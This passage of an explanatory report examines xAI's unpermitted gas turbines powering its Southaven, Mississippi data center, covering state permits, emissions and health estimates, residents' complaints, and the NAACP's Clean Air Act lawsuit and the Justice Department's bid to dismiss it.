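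The order's reason is that the 13 are among 14 turbines with selective catalytic reduction and a second catalyst for carbon monoxide and organic vapors, and the state judged that these could meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. The state makes no such claim for the other 55, which use purified water to cool the flame, a method that cuts nitrogen oxides by much less. All 42 turbines that xAI added from March onward use this method, even though Whitlock had asked for additional controls. The order nevertheless records that the company "implemented such controls".

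xAI made some concessions in return. It can bring in no more temporary turbines, must report retirements every two weeks, and must test the exhaust of the 14 cleaner units. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its exemption. The state, for its part, agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements". That sentence is an agreement between a regulator and the company it regulates, signed while the NAACP's lawsuit was pending, and a federal judge has since held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

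Each turbine's 12-month limit runs separately, so the order lets a temporary power plant operate at the site for almost two years, from August 2025 to July 2027. Environmental groups said the order would prolong "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*.

On this schedule, 58 temporary turbines should still be at Southaven in early December 2026, unless xAI has retired some early. Sixteen must stop by the end of the month, which would leave 42. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported that xAI was using eight more turbines under a state permit with a 25% higher limit for volatile organic compounds. The SELC has challenged that approval.

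### The permit for a permanent plant

The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, two-thirds of what xAI's temporary fleet reached in July.

MDEQ released the draft permit on January 16, 2026, and held one public hearing, on February 17. NAACP (2026) objected that the comment period was due to close the same day. More than 300 people came to the hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. Local news reported that no member of the state's permit board attended and nobody from xAI spoke.

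The seven-member board approved the permit unanimously on March 10, an election day, at a meeting in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven. According to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had told President Trump at the White House a week earlier that xAI would build 1.2 gigawatts of its own power. The permit requires pollution controls on the turbines and computer modeling of how their exhaust spreads, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The state describes the permit's emission limits as the strictest that apply to turbines at a major source. Brent Mayo, the xAI executive who had received Whitlock's letter, told the board that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law".

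The Mississippi Free Press reported that the permanent turbines would replace the 27 temporary ones then on the site. Two weeks later, xAI began adding 42 more turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) appealed the permit on April 9 for the NAACP, the Safe and Sound Coalition (a group of Southaven residents), and Young, Gifted & Green. It argued that MDEQ had relied on xAI's own modeling, which left out some pollution from the plant and from other sources nearby, and that MDEQ's rules required xAI to obtain offsets, which are emissions cuts by other local polluters that make up for some of the new pollution. The SELC also says that internal emails showed MDEQ in a "rush" to approve the permit and that officials later admitted to following xAI's schedule. The state says the process took about seven months.

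In November the board heard two days of testimony on its own decision and upheld the permit. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described this as the regulator ruling "in favor of itself". By July xAI already had at least 27 of the 41 turbines under construction.

### The grid connection

A large enough grid connection could eventually make some of the gas plant unnecessary. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that xAI was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

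TVA has confirmed much less. Its agenda for the August board meeting lists the item only as "Load Greater than 100 MW" (TVA, 2026). The board approved the request for MZX Tech on August 20 without disclosing the total load or the terms. Dan Pratt of TVA said that MZX Tech would buy power directly from TVA at a new, higher rate for data centers, and that xAI would build the lines and transformers. Voltgrid News found no TVA statement on the voltage, the gigawatt figure or a date.

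The two accounts are compatible because "greater than 100" has no upper limit. But Musk's figure could be nearly ten times the amount TVA has put on record, and the Memphis utility supplies less than 160 megawatts to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined.

Even a full gigawatt might not let xAI retire many turbines, because the company is still expanding. It has two more data centers under way in Southaven, which it calls Gun Range and Spam, the latter named after the meat factory on the site. For *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, Harress (2026) asked the company, eight city officials and MDEQ to confirm the plans for Spam. None did, but Musk later announced both buildings on X.

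### Living next to the plant

The Southaven plant stands between two neighborhoods. The Safe and Sound Coalition counted at least 10 schools, three daycares, 11 parks and 27 churches within two miles. On the Tennessee side, about 94% of the people within five miles are Black, according to a Reuters analysis. Southaven's population is more racially mixed.

Noise is the most common complaint. Residents compare it to a jet engine, and Scientific American's reporter described a drone that came through the walls of nearby homes. An acoustics firm, Roland, Woolworth & Associates, reported in March that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. xAI has built a $7 million sound wall, but the reporter found that it did little to reduce the noise. The company says it is also investing in silencers and quieter turbines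 and often reconfigures the plant to make it quieter. In June residents filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

Taylor Logsdon, whose children say the noise keeps them awake, is one of the plaintiffs. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper and their mortgage is about $500 a month, so she doubts they could afford to move.

Krystal Polk has a house across the road from the plant, on land her great-great-grandparents bought. She has asthma, and she told Floodlight that she had emptied the house and given up her plan to retire there. She learned about the plant when black fences went up. When TVA built a gas plant nearby years ago, its staff visited the family several times beforehand, but she says nobody from xAI ever did. Company representatives have stopped her relatives near the property to ask what they were doing, and she and her children now carry tax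 records to prove they own it.

Residents disagree less than the Memphis groups about what they want. Shannon Samsa, a physician's assistant who grew up in Southaven, helped collect more than 1,000 signatures asking the state to shut the plant down. Others want a contact at the company. Jason Haley, who lives next to the site, told the permit board that residents could reach xAI only through the mayor.

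### Why the state and the city support it

Governor Tate Reeves has called xAI's Southaven expansion, worth more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in Mississippi's history. Mayor Darren Musselwhite said in January that it could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. He expected the city's share to equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget in 2028.

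The tax revenue is the stronger part of this case. One hundred jobs is few for $20 billion, or about $200 million per job. Harress also reports that data centers in Mississippi, including these, receive large tax incentives that can last for decades. Still, a mid-sized city would struggle to turn down that much money. Alderman George Payne told Scientific American, "It's hard for any community to just say no". He also said that AI scared him "to death", but that nobody could stop it now.

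Payne and his fellow alderman William Jerome intend to hold xAI to its promise of a quieter permanent plant. Jerome, who signed a nondisclosure agreement days before the announcement, advises other cities to keep data centers far from homes.

### Reliance on the regulator and use of the border

xAI has a good claim to have relied on MDEQ's advice at the start. It asked before it installed anything, it got a written answer, and the agency has defended that answer ever since. For the 18 turbines of August 2025, this is a better explanation than an intention to evade the law.

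It explains the later turbines less well. When xAI wrote to MDEQ in July 2025, it already knew that the exemption was in dispute, because the NAACP had threatened five weeks earlier to sue over the same argument in Memphis. By March 2026 the EPA had restated its position and the NAACP had given notice of a second suit, over Southaven. xAI then more than doubled the fleet, using turbines without catalytic controls. Nothing in the letter prohibited that, but the letter was about a temporary measure during construction, which makes it weak support for 1,776 megawatts of turbines.

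There is less evidence that xAI chose Mississippi to escape a stricter regulator. Shelby County had accepted the same exemption, and the Southaven site was attractive anyway because it had been a power plant before. A senior xAI manager called the Southaven plan "copy and paste" from Colossus 1, in a remark that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted to the EPA. This suggests that xAI was repeating a method that had worked, more than looking for a weaker regulator. Crossing the border still helped xAI, because the decision went to an agency that had not just received 1,700 comments about the company's turbines. The more important difference was between how MDEQ and the EPA read the law, and the EPA left it unresolved by referring questions back to the states.

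A newer case doesn't fit the reliance explanation. In November 2026 MDEQ alleged that an xAI subsidiary had started building a data center in Southaven without the necessary water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company is cooperating, and nobody has ruled on the allegation. The fines could reach $6.1 million, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). A site the size of Colossus 2 would bring in that much revenue in five or six hours, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

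## What is known about the pollution and its effects on health

xAI does not publish hourly emissions from its Southaven turbines, and Mississippi does not require continuous monitors on the temporary ones. Almost every figure in the dispute is therefore an estimate, and people on both sides quote figures that measure different things as if they were comparable. A plant's potential emissions are what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. Its actual emissions depend on how much the operator runs it. Air measurements show how much of a pollutant is present in a place, but not necessarily where it came from. Estimates of deaths and costs come from models, and nobody seems to have checked these against hospital records from Memphis or Southaven.

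### How much the turbines emit

The first 27 turbines at the Southaven plant could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which probably makes the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in greater Memphis, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP jointly with the Southern Environmental Law Center, says the turbines could also emit up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year.

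Estimates of nitrogen oxide emissions rose as xAI added turbines. In May 2026 the NAACP estimated that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons, Scientific American reported. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) used manufacturers' emissions data that xAI's consultant had sent to the state. Its estimate was close to 2,500 tons for 30 turbines running continuously at 80% of capacity, according to Stanciuc. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported estimates for 59 turbines of 4,400 tons, based on xAI's own data, and 5,300 tons, from an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, who identified the turbine models in aerial images.

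The best estimate of the fleet's actual emissions is much lower, at about 216 kilograms an hour between April and July, or roughly 2,100 US tons a year. It comes from *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from two universities in Hong Kong that names no funder. The preprint combines emission rates for each turbine model with the running hours that xAI's consultant reported for June 2026.

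| Source of the estimate | Turbines at Southaven | Kind of figure | Nitrogen oxides (US tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP complaint | 27 | Potential | more than 1,700 |
| NAACP motion, in Scientific American | 33 | Potential | 2,508 |
| Reuters, in Stanciuc | 30 | Potential, at 80% of capacity | close to 2,500 |
| xAI's data, in WPLN | 59 | Potential | 4,400 |
| Environmental Integrity Project, in WPLN | 59 | Potential | 5,300 |
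| Qiang and colleagues | Whole fleet, April to July 2026 | Estimated actual | about 2,100 |

These numbers differ so much because they cover different amounts of generating capacity. If the 27 turbines in the complaint have a capacity of 495 megawatts, the usual figure, and run every hour of the year, they generate about 4.3 million megawatt-hours. The complaint's 1,700 tons (3.4 million pounds) of nitrogen oxides is then 0.78 pounds per megawatt-hour. At the same rate, the 1,775 megawatts installed by July would emit about 6,100 tons a year.

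That result depends on the starting capacity. The state's later list gives the same 27 turbines a capacity of 576 megawatts, which lowers the rate to 0.67 pounds and the total to about 5,200 tons. Scaling up also assumes that the newer turbines are as clean as the older ones, but 14 of the first 27 have selective catalytic reduction and none of the next 42 do.

Still, the estimated emissions per unit of electricity are similar. WPLN gives the 59 turbines a capacity of 1,400 megawatts, so if its two totals also assume full-time running, xAI's data imply 0.72 pounds per megawatt-hour and the analyst's estimate implies 0.86. Qiang and colleagues' figures average about 0.81. The gap between 6,100 tons and 2,100 tons therefore comes almost entirely from how much the turbines ran. The Hong Kong estimates imply an average output of a little under 600 megawatts from April to July, when xAI had between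 1,000 and 1,800 megawatts installed.

The permit dispute depends on potential emissions, which are far above the 250-ton threshold in every estimate. Actual emissions are a better guide to what people breathed.

Catalytic controls cut the nitrogen oxides in a turbine's exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2, according to a passage that Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted on his blog. If the volume of exhaust stays the same and the equipment always works as rated, that is a 78% reduction, which would bring the complaint's 1,700 tons down to about 380. For a turbine that starts at 25 parts per million, the reduction is 92%. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines without catalytic controls at Southaven generated about 78% of the electricity in the spring and early summer of 2026 but emitted 98% of the nitrogen oxides.

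### The region's smog, asthma and other polluters

Memphis had a smog problem before xAI arrived. The opponents themselves wrote in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* that the city's ozone exceeded the federal standard in 2023 for the third year in a row. By June 2025, four of the area's five monitors were over the limit, up from none three years earlier, according to the SELC petition quoted in *xAI Colossus Memphis*. The American Lung Association gave both Shelby and DeSoto counties an F for high-ozone days between 2022 and 2024. The first turbines arrived in June 2024, so they can't explain most of this record.

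DeSoto County is nevertheless officially designated as meeting federal air standards. Mississippi's draft plan for keeping ozone within the limit projects emissions out to 2036, but Qiang and colleagues found that it leaves out the temporary turbines.

Asthma was also already common. In May 2025 Wittenberg reported that the part of South Memphis around Colossus 1 led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. In August 2025 TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* ranked Memphis second in the country for such visits and seventh for asthma deaths. Stanciuc reports that estimated asthma rates are above the county average in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the Southaven turbines. These figures show that many residents are vulnerable to more pollution, but they don't show that the turbines made them ill.

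The same caution applies to a widely repeated claim about cancer. TIME reported that a 2013 study found a cancer rate in Southwest Memphis four times the national average. *xAI Colossus Memphis* describes the result as a modelled risk from toxic chemicals in the air, mainly benzene and formaldehyde, which would make it an estimate rather than a count of patients. Either way, the study came out 11 years before xAI arrived in Memphis.

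The other polluters near Colossus 1 include a Valero refinery that can process 195,000 barrels of oil a day, a steel mill and TVA's Allen gas plant. The NAACP estimated that the Southaven turbines could emit about 26 times as much nitrogen oxides as Allen. The difference is large partly because Allen is a modern plant that burns gas efficiently. The complaint's claim about the "largest industrial source" doesn't cover cars and trucks, which in most American cities together emit more nitrogen oxides than any single plant.

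WPLN called xAI the largest source of nitrogen oxides in Tennessee by comparing its potential emissions with the actual emissions of the Cumberland coal plant, 3,921 tons a year. Cumberland emits nearly twice as much as Qiang and colleagues estimate for xAI. WPLN's ranking of xAI as the region's second-largest climate polluter has the same problem. It relies on the SELC's estimate of 7 million to 8 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which assumes that the turbines run full time.

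### Air measurements around Colossus 1

The best-known images of pollution at Colossus 1 are the weakest evidence of how much there was. On May 13, 2025, the environmental group Oilfield Witness filmed the site with the kind of infrared camera inspectors use to find methane leaks. Gas Outlook's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reported that Tim Doty, a retired Texas regulator, reviewed the footage and saw a "significant emission plume" that seemed to drift off the property. The video shows that turbines were running after the chamber of commerce had said they were "being demobilized". It can't show how much gas was in the plume, and cameras like this detect methane and heat, not nitrogen oxides. The aerial thermal images from Memphis and Southaven likewise show which turbines were hot but not what they emitted.

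In June 2025 the city announced that an outside firm it had hired to test the air had found no dangerous levels of the 10 pollutants it tested for (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions*). The firm took readings at three locations over two 12-hour periods. According to TIME, it put monitors underneath buildings, which may not have followed EPA guidance. The SELC's strongest objection was that the tests left out ozone.

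The short duration seems a more serious flaw than the lack of ozone readings. Ozone often peaks far downwind, so a reading next to the site would have revealed little about xAI's contribution. But two half-days of testing can easily miss the calm, hot weather in which pollution builds up, or take place while the turbines are running at low load. The results are some evidence against constant, very high levels near the monitors, but they show little else.

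Mayor Young's administration also asked Chunrong Jia, a professor of environmental health at the University of Memphis, to model the effect of the turbines. According to Hardiman, in *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*, he found that they did not threaten local air quality if xAI's claims were accurate. The city did not pay Jia, so he had no obvious financial reason to please it. But he relied on xAI's own figures and modelled only the 15 turbines in its permit application, when the site had 35. Jia acknowledged "huge uncertainty". His result may be a fair forecast for the 15 permitted turbines, but it doesn't address the residents' complaint about all 35.

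TIME then asked Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee to analyze public satellite data. They compared levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, before and after June 2024, adjusting for the weather. The average level rose by 3%. The highest hourly level rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown. Tarbell Grants, which funds journalism about AI, supported TIME's article.

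The 79% increase in the peak got the most attention, and Austin Dalgo, a doctor in South Memphis, called it "alarming". Fu and Sun argued that peaks matter more to health than averages, which is reasonable for a gas that can set off asthma attacks. But a peak depends on one extreme reading, and TIME gave no margin of error for it or comparison with other cities. The 3% increase in the average is small enough that many other things could have caused it.

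Fu and Sun mentioned traffic and the Allen plant, which was running more, as other possible sources of nitrogen dioxide. xAI may be partly responsible for Allen's increased output, because TVA had allocated it 150 megawatts, about 13% of the plant's capacity. On this evidence, Colossus 1 probably added to local nitrogen dioxide, but nobody has shown by how much.

In July 2025 Memphis Community Against Pollution announced a $250,000 study with nine ground monitors around the city, which could have answered more questions about the pollution. KeShaun Pearson expected a full report that September, but no results seem to have appeared since.

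### What satellites recorded at Southaven

The evidence for Southaven is much better because Qiang and colleagues designed their study to separate the turbines' pollution from pollution from other sources. They took the average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the plant and subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away. Then they compared this difference in 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. This method removes seasonal effects and most region-wide pollution.

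From April to July 2026 the difference grew by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier average over the plant. The margin of error is wide, from about 26% to 74%, but the whole range is well above zero. A second satellite instrument with a different orbit also recorded a rise. Relative to each place's normal variation, the increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the country. In August and September the increase was more than twice as large.

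Qiang and colleagues then tested whether the turbines were the cause:

- **Timing:** The increase was small until March 2026, while the plant had less than 700 megawatts, and grew when xAI expanded it that spring.
- **Wind:** The extra nitrogen dioxide lay downwind of the turbines and built up when the wind was weak, as it would around a local source.
- **Distance:** It fell by half within about 4 kilometers.
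- **Other sources:** The two nearby TVA plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had no detectable effect.

It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of this. However, the satellite measures nitrogen dioxide in a column of air reaching up from the ground, not the concentration at head height, and the study's main results cover only noon to 4 p.m. The increase of about 50% therefore does not mean that people breathed about 50% more nitrogen dioxide.

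About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a clear increase. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee. About 76% are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line.

Regulators have no ground monitor there to check the result. The nearest recently active monitors for nitrogen dioxide are 25 and 28 kilometers away, and the closer one had reported no data for 2026 by May. Residents have tried to measure the pollution themselves. Taylor Logsdon's three monitors recorded fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time over four months, according to a preliminary analysis that Scientific American cites. The monitors can't distinguish the power plant's particles from those of other sources, such as traffic or smoke.

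### What the health models estimate

Local opponents often cite a cost of $30 million to $44 million a year. The estimate comes from a study by EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy that the biostatistician Michael Cork founded with Francesca Dominici, his doctoral adviser at Harvard. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the study and announced it in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), the day before the public hearing on the permanent plant.

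That timing reflects the fact that Cork estimated the damage from the 41 permanent turbines, not from the unpermitted turbines that the NAACP is suing over. The draft permit would have allowed the permanent plant to emit nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year, plus hundreds of tons of gases that form more particles downwind. Cork calculated that fine particles could rise by as much as 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities, including Whitehaven and Southaven. The annual limit that the EPA set in 2024 is 9 micrograms. Cork's cost estimate includes early deaths, asthma, heart attacks, hospital visits and missed school days.

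Mississippi's regulator reached a more favorable conclusion about the same plant. At the hearing, Jaricus Whitlock said the plant could comply with all state and federal air quality standards if it kept to its permit, according to the Memphis Flyer. Both men could be right, because fine particles have no known safe level and a plant that meets every standard can still cause some illness.

Qiang and colleagues estimated that the temporary fleet would cause 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. They counted only deaths from particles that form when nitrogen oxides react in the air. These reactions take hours, so the pollution travels a long way before the particles form, and about half of the deaths would occur more than 150 kilometers from the plant. About 1.5 deaths a year would occur in Tennessee and about 0.8 in Mississippi, with the rest in other states.

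The two cost estimates look similar by coincidence, because Cork modelled a cleaner plant but counted more pollutants and more kinds of illness. Applying his broader method to the temporary turbines would probably give a figure above $49 million.

The reliability of such models is disputed. In a separate case, We Energies, a utility defending its own gas plants, complained that researchers had misused two common tools, including the model behind the figure of 4.4 deaths. It said the EPA does not recommend using them that way, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. In an interview for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Cork said it can be surprisingly hard to find out how much pollution a plant emits, because comprehensive data on running hours are often missing. The Fluvanna Review's *Health study estimates air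 pollution impacts from proposed Tenaska expansion* reported that he stressed that the results of a similar study in Virginia were statistical projections, not measurements.

Qiang and colleagues' estimate rose to 6.0 deaths when they used a different air quality model, and to 8.5 when they used a newer study of how particles affect mortality. None of these figures includes particles emitted directly by the turbines, deaths from ozone, or asthma in children who breathe nitrogen dioxide. Leaving out asthma matters most near the plant, since that is what residents complain about. Alexis Humphreys, who lives in Boxtown, told TIME that in July 2025 she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years. Dalgo said he "wouldn't be surprised" if some of his patients' breathing problems came from the turbines. Neither account can establish a cause, and no study has yet tested the link.

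### How large the local effect is

Supporters of xAI have mostly made the skeptical case with jokes and general assurances. Bobby White of the chamber of commerce told TIME that people complain about the turbines at public meetings and then drive home in cars that smoke like a barbecue. Supporters could make a much better case using the research opponents are most likely to cite.

Several findings suggest that the turbines add little to the region's health problems. Average nitrogen dioxide around Colossus 1 rose by only 3%. At Southaven the increase stayed small while the plant had less than 700 megawatts, and Colossus 1 never had much more than 420. The region had smog and asthma before xAI arrived. Models predict few deaths, most of them far from Memphis. Grid electricity also causes deaths, largely because some of it comes from coal. When Qiang and colleagues added sulfur dioxide and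 directly emitted particles to the comparison, the turbines did about as much damage per megawatt-hour as grid power. Fitting the temporary turbines with catalytic controls would prevent damage worth less than 8% of the cost of the controls over the turbines' remaining time at the site.

Much of this is right, and it is a reason to be wary of Dalgo's phrase "public health crisis", at least for Colossus 1. The argument is weaker for Southaven after March 2026, where the turbines almost certainly caused the large rise in nitrogen dioxide. The comparison with the grid also averages harm across different people. Coal plants do their damage elsewhere, while the nitrogen dioxide from Southaven collects over neighborhoods with high rates of asthma. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's.

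xAI also had a cleaner option than either the grid or the turbines it chose. With catalytic controls, Qiang and colleagues found, the turbines would do less damage than grid power under every model they tried. Controls on the whole fleet would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Shelby County already requires them at Colossus 1, on the same model of turbine that has them at Southaven.

Whether pollution controls are worth their cost depends on how long the equipment lasts. On a new turbine, they take nine or ten years to prevent enough damage to cover their cost, much longer than the turbine would spend at any temporary site. But the company that leases turbines to xAI writes them off over 25 years and can move them to other customers. Over 30 years, the benefits would be about one and a half times the cost. Adding controls to an old turbine for its last few months in Southaven may well be a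 poor use of money, but buying a new turbine without them is harder to justify.

Removing the turbines will further test Qiang and colleagues' explanation. Under the state's timetable, the cleaner ones leave first, at the end of December 2026, so the fleet still authorized in January will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per megawatt of capacity than the December fleet. Most of the remaining turbines must stop between March and July 2027. If the explanation is right, nitrogen dioxide around Southaven should then fall clearly below its 2026 level.

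## The NAACP lawsuit and the federal government's intervention

By the spring of 2026, no public agency was going to enforce the Clean Air Act against the Southaven plant. Mississippi's regulator thought the turbines needed no permits, Shelby County had no authority across the state line, and the EPA had brought no case. The Act lets private parties bring enforcement suits when agencies do not. On April 14, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Chief Judge Debra Brown, an Obama appointee, is presiding over the case, *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.*

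### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act allows private parties to bring citizen suits against a company for exceeding an emission limit or building without a required permit, or against the EPA for neglecting a duty. Before suing a company, they must usually give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the EPA. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

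The notice gives the government a chance to act first. If the EPA or the state files its own civil action and pursues it diligently, the citizen suit cannot go ahead. The EPA can also join a citizen suit at any time.

Plaintiffs who win receive no damages. The court can order the company to comply and to pay penalties, but the money goes to the US Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that the court can direct to local health or environmental projects.

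A federal judge can rule on Mississippi's permit rules because they are part of a state implementation plan, the state's program for meeting federal air standards. Once the EPA approves such a plan, federal courts can enforce it.

### The complaint and the request for an injunction

The NAACP alleges that xAI violated Mississippi's air quality plan, the federal permit program for large new sources, and federal limits on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It also argues that the state's regulator has no authority to exempt a source covered by the Clean Air Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

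On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued. In Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, its lawyers complained that xAI had responded to the allegations by adding turbines. The state's later list of turbines supports their claim.

The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. As of November 22, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* listed no decision on the request, more than six months after the NAACP made it. The latest development it listed was Brown's October 30 ruling rejecting xAI's attempt to have the case dismissed.

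### xAI's defenses and Judge Brown's answers

xAI contends that its trailer-mounted turbines are temporary mobile units, exempt from the permit rules for stationary sources, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Brown disagreed. Mississippi's plan adopts the federal rules on this point, and under those rules the plant is not a mobile source, Stan reported. Local opponents had made a similar argument against exempting the Memphis turbines in August 2024, but the county board that heard their appeal never decided the question.

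xAI said it had relied on a written opinion from Mississippi's regulator that the company needed no permits. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. A company with a regulator's written approval can therefore still face a citizen suit if the regulator misread the law.

Brown held that the NAACP has statutory standing, meaning that the Clean Air Act authorizes it to bring this suit. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) gave this part of the ruling the most prominence.

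According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, xAI argued that the whole citizen-suit provision violates Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. The company also invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can give government power to private parties. Brown rejected both arguments. She wrote that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

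The October 30 ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether xAI was liable. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those claims, including how much the plant could emit.

xAI is nevertheless in a weak position. Its main defense was about the meaning of the rules, and the judge has now rejected it. The facts look harder to contest, since the state has listed every turbine and every published estimate of the plant's potential emissions is far above the permit threshold. xAI's best chance of winning may be on appeal.

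### What a penalty would cost

The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations, though the Justice Department has called the amounts at stake "staggering".

The maximum penalty for one continuous violation, at $124,426 a day, is about $45 million a year. If each of the 27 turbines in the complaint is a separate violation, the maximum is about $1.2 billion a year. Those turbines can generate 495 megawatts. Cleanview estimates annual revenue of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, so a data center using all of that power would bring in $4.95 billion to $5.94 billion a year.

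| How the court might count | Maximum penalty per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for the whole plant | $45 million | 0.8–0.9% |
| One for each of the three sets of rules | $136 million | 2.3–2.8% |
| One for each of 27 turbines | $1.2 billion | 21–25% |
| Each turbine under each set of rules | $3.7 billion | 62–74% |

If penalties were counted once for the whole site, a full year of violations would cost xAI about three days' revenue. A company choosing between that and waiting months for a permit would start its turbines. If penalties were counted separately for each turbine, the total would be 75 to 90 days' revenue, which could wipe out the profit from starting early. But a company would also discount that total by the chance of having to pay it. If xAI had put that chance at one in four, the expected cost would have been only 5% or 6% of a year's revenue.

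Brown has not said how she would count violations. The NAACP's argument could make larger penalties harder to win. To show that the site needed a major-source permit, the NAACP treats dozens of turbines as one power plant, so xAI could reply that running one plant without a permit is one violation. The NAACP could answer that xAI brought in the turbines over many months and needed permission each time it expanded.

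These are also maximums. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider the seriousness of the violation, what the company gained from it, and any good-faith efforts to comply. xAI's gain would support a high penalty, but the regulator's letter would support a lower one, at least for the turbines xAI installed before the EPA restated its position in January 2026.

An injunction would be a much stronger deterrent than a penalty. By the same estimates, losing 495 megawatts would cost xAI $13.6 million to $16.3 million in revenue a day, at least 109 times the daily penalty for one violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as a separate violation, the penalty would still be only $3.4 million a day. xAI could replace some of the lost power from the grid, so the true loss might be much smaller, but it would probably still exceed any likely penalty.

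### The Justice Department's motion

On June 15, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked Brown to let the government join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it permanently. The argument has three steps:

1. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in any citizen suit at any time.
2. A party that intervenes as a plaintiff has a plaintiff's rights, and under the federal court rules a plaintiff can drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint.
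3. The government can therefore join the NAACP's case and end it, whether or not the NAACP agrees.

The last step is weak because a plaintiff can normally drop only its own claims. To support it, the department relied on the relationship between citizens and the government under the Act. In *Gwaltney* (1987), a case about the similar Clean Water Act, the Supreme Court said that citizen suits should supplement government enforcement rather than supplant it. The Court worried that private plaintiffs might seek penalties the EPA had given up in return for a company's compliance. The department argued that the NAACP was interfering even more, because here the government wanted no enforcement at all.

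The department also made a constitutional argument, narrower than xAI's. It said that collecting fines for the Treasury is an executive function, so a law that let private parties do it over the president's objection would raise serious doubts under Article II. It argued that courts should avoid those doubts by interpreting the Act to give the government the power to dismiss such suits.

The department anticipated two objections. The first is that the government can already block a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act by bringing and diligently pursuing its own. The department argued that having to prosecute xAI to stop the NAACP would itself violate Article II, since the president can decide not to prosecute anyone. The second is that Congress explicitly gave the government the power to dismiss private plaintiffs' cases in the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against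 the government, but not in the Clean Air Act. The department replied that the False Claims Act shows what a constitutional system of private enforcement needs.

Before this case, the United States had never intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*, which added that no court had adopted the government's central argument. In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, the NAACP's lawyers accused the Justice Department of seeking a veto over communities' lawsuits.

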